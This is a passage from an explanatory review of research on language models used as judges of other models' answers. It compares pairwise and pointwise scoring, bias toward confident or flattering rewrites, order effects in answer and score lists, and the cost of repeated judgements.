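Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features of an answer mislead models more when they compare answers than when they score them. They took pairs of answers to 80 questions and recorded which answer each of four open models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more complicated or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewrite reversed 35 percent of the comparison verdicts and about 9 percent of the score-based ones.

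That gap alone doesn't show that scores are more accurate. A judge that gives every answer a 7 will never change its verdict, and some rewrites may have improved the answer. A second experiment dealt with both problems by using formatting instructions that a computer could check. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases. Comparisons tied in 2 to 7 percent and tended to favour the more confident, complicated or flattering answer. When one answer broke an instruction, both methods usually identified the better one. But when the worse answer also sounded confident, scores remained about as accurate as before, while comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two of the three instructions.

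The simpler of two possible explanations for this is rounding. Suppose two answers about bread are both worth 7, but a confident tone adds 0.2 to the model's score for one of them before rounding. Both still get a 7 when the model rates them separately, but the confident answer wins every direct comparison because even a tiny difference decides the result.

Rounding can't explain why comparisons went wrong when the confident answer was clearly worse. If that answer deserves a 6 and its tone raises it only to 6.2, it should still lose to a 7. Seeing the answers side by side must also have led the judge to give more weight to tone, or less to the broken instruction. Two answers to one prompt share a topic and often much of their content, so a difference in tone stands out even if it is irrelevant.

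Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had reported the same weakness and proposed having the model write a separate assessment of each answer before comparing them. This reduced the bias on a test designed to mislead judges, and also did better than separate scoring on an ordinary test.

Newer judges are still open to this kind of influence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of answers that were both correct but not equally clear. The models chose the clearer answer 94 to 98 percent of the time. That fell to between 77 and 84 percent after the researchers added padding or an emotional tone to one of the answers. Unlike GPT-3.5, which rewarded padding, these models penalised it. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear,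 which would justify part of the drop. The study tested only comparisons, so it isn't known whether scoring would still make models this recent less susceptible.

### Could comparing mislead people too?

Both mechanisms could apply to people. A confident tone is easy to notice, and someone who has to choose between two equally good answers may use it to decide. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work on how style sways human judges, but they didn't test human judges in their own study.

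The human evidence described earlier is mixed. Comparing essays didn't make examiners favour long ones, and comparing seems to have helped translators mark errors consistently. But in one case from Bansal and colleagues, people who compared chatbot answers preferred one that raters had marked down for not following the instructions.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to rate or compare pairs of answers, rewriting one answer in each pair to sound more confident, and seeing which group's verdicts changed more. A third group could pick the best and worst of four answers. One confident answer might stand out more among four than between two, but the other three would also give readers more qualities to compare.

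### Order effects

Models can favour an answer because of where it appears in the request. This bias used to be a serious problem but is much smaller in some recent models. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same request twice. The difference was 37 and 21 per 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024, and 6 or lower for the five from 2026.

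Order effects are still common elsewhere. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper models that return only a probability for each option, and all of them had an order bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and often picked the sound design in one order but not the other. The order could change the choice even for the more capable models, which were able to find the flaw. When these models chose correctly, their reasons identified it more than 86 percent of the time.

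Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem, but the order in which the possible scores are listed affects the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open models a list of five possible scores, each with a description, and varied the order of the list. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased model would pick each position 20 percent of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the score in the last position 31 percent of the time and the one in the first position 12 percent. Other models favoured the first position. Reordering the list changed the top-scoring answer for 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Averaging the scores from a few random orders removed most of the resulting error.

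Answer order is harder to balance in best-worst questions than in pairs. A developer can present a pair in both possible orders and combine the results. Four answers have 24 possible orders, although four requests are enough to put each answer in each position once: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

There is little evidence on how much the order of answers affects current models when they judge several at once. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) had models rank four answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. But it didn't also repeat the original order, so its results can't separate order effects from chance.

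The other answers in a question can also affect a model's choice. Tripathi and colleagues had two older Llama 3 models judge three answers together, then replaced one of the answers. The models' ranking of the two unchanged answers reversed in 7 to 17 percent of cases, more often when the replaced answer came first in the list.

### Why more judgements help less

Bagdon and colleagues point out that asking the same model again doesn't add a new opinion the way asking another person does. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 judges repeated 91 to 98 percent of their verdicts on real user questions, so they would probably repeat most of their mistakes too.

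Adding other models may not help much either. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same requests tended to mislead both ordinary language models and the cheaper ones that return only probabilities. How easily each request changed the verdicts had a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Comparing a sample of the verdicts with careful human judgements is therefore a better check than asking more models.

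Best-worst scaling also saves less when a model is the judge. The five judges from 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons. Comparing all six pairs of four answers in both orders takes 12 requests, or between 0.4 and 9 cents per prompt at those prices. A developer can usually afford that, and it ranks the two middle answers, which a best-worst question leaves unordered, without letting a third answer influence the choice. If the model's probabilities are available, averaged ratings cost even less and keep information about overall quality.
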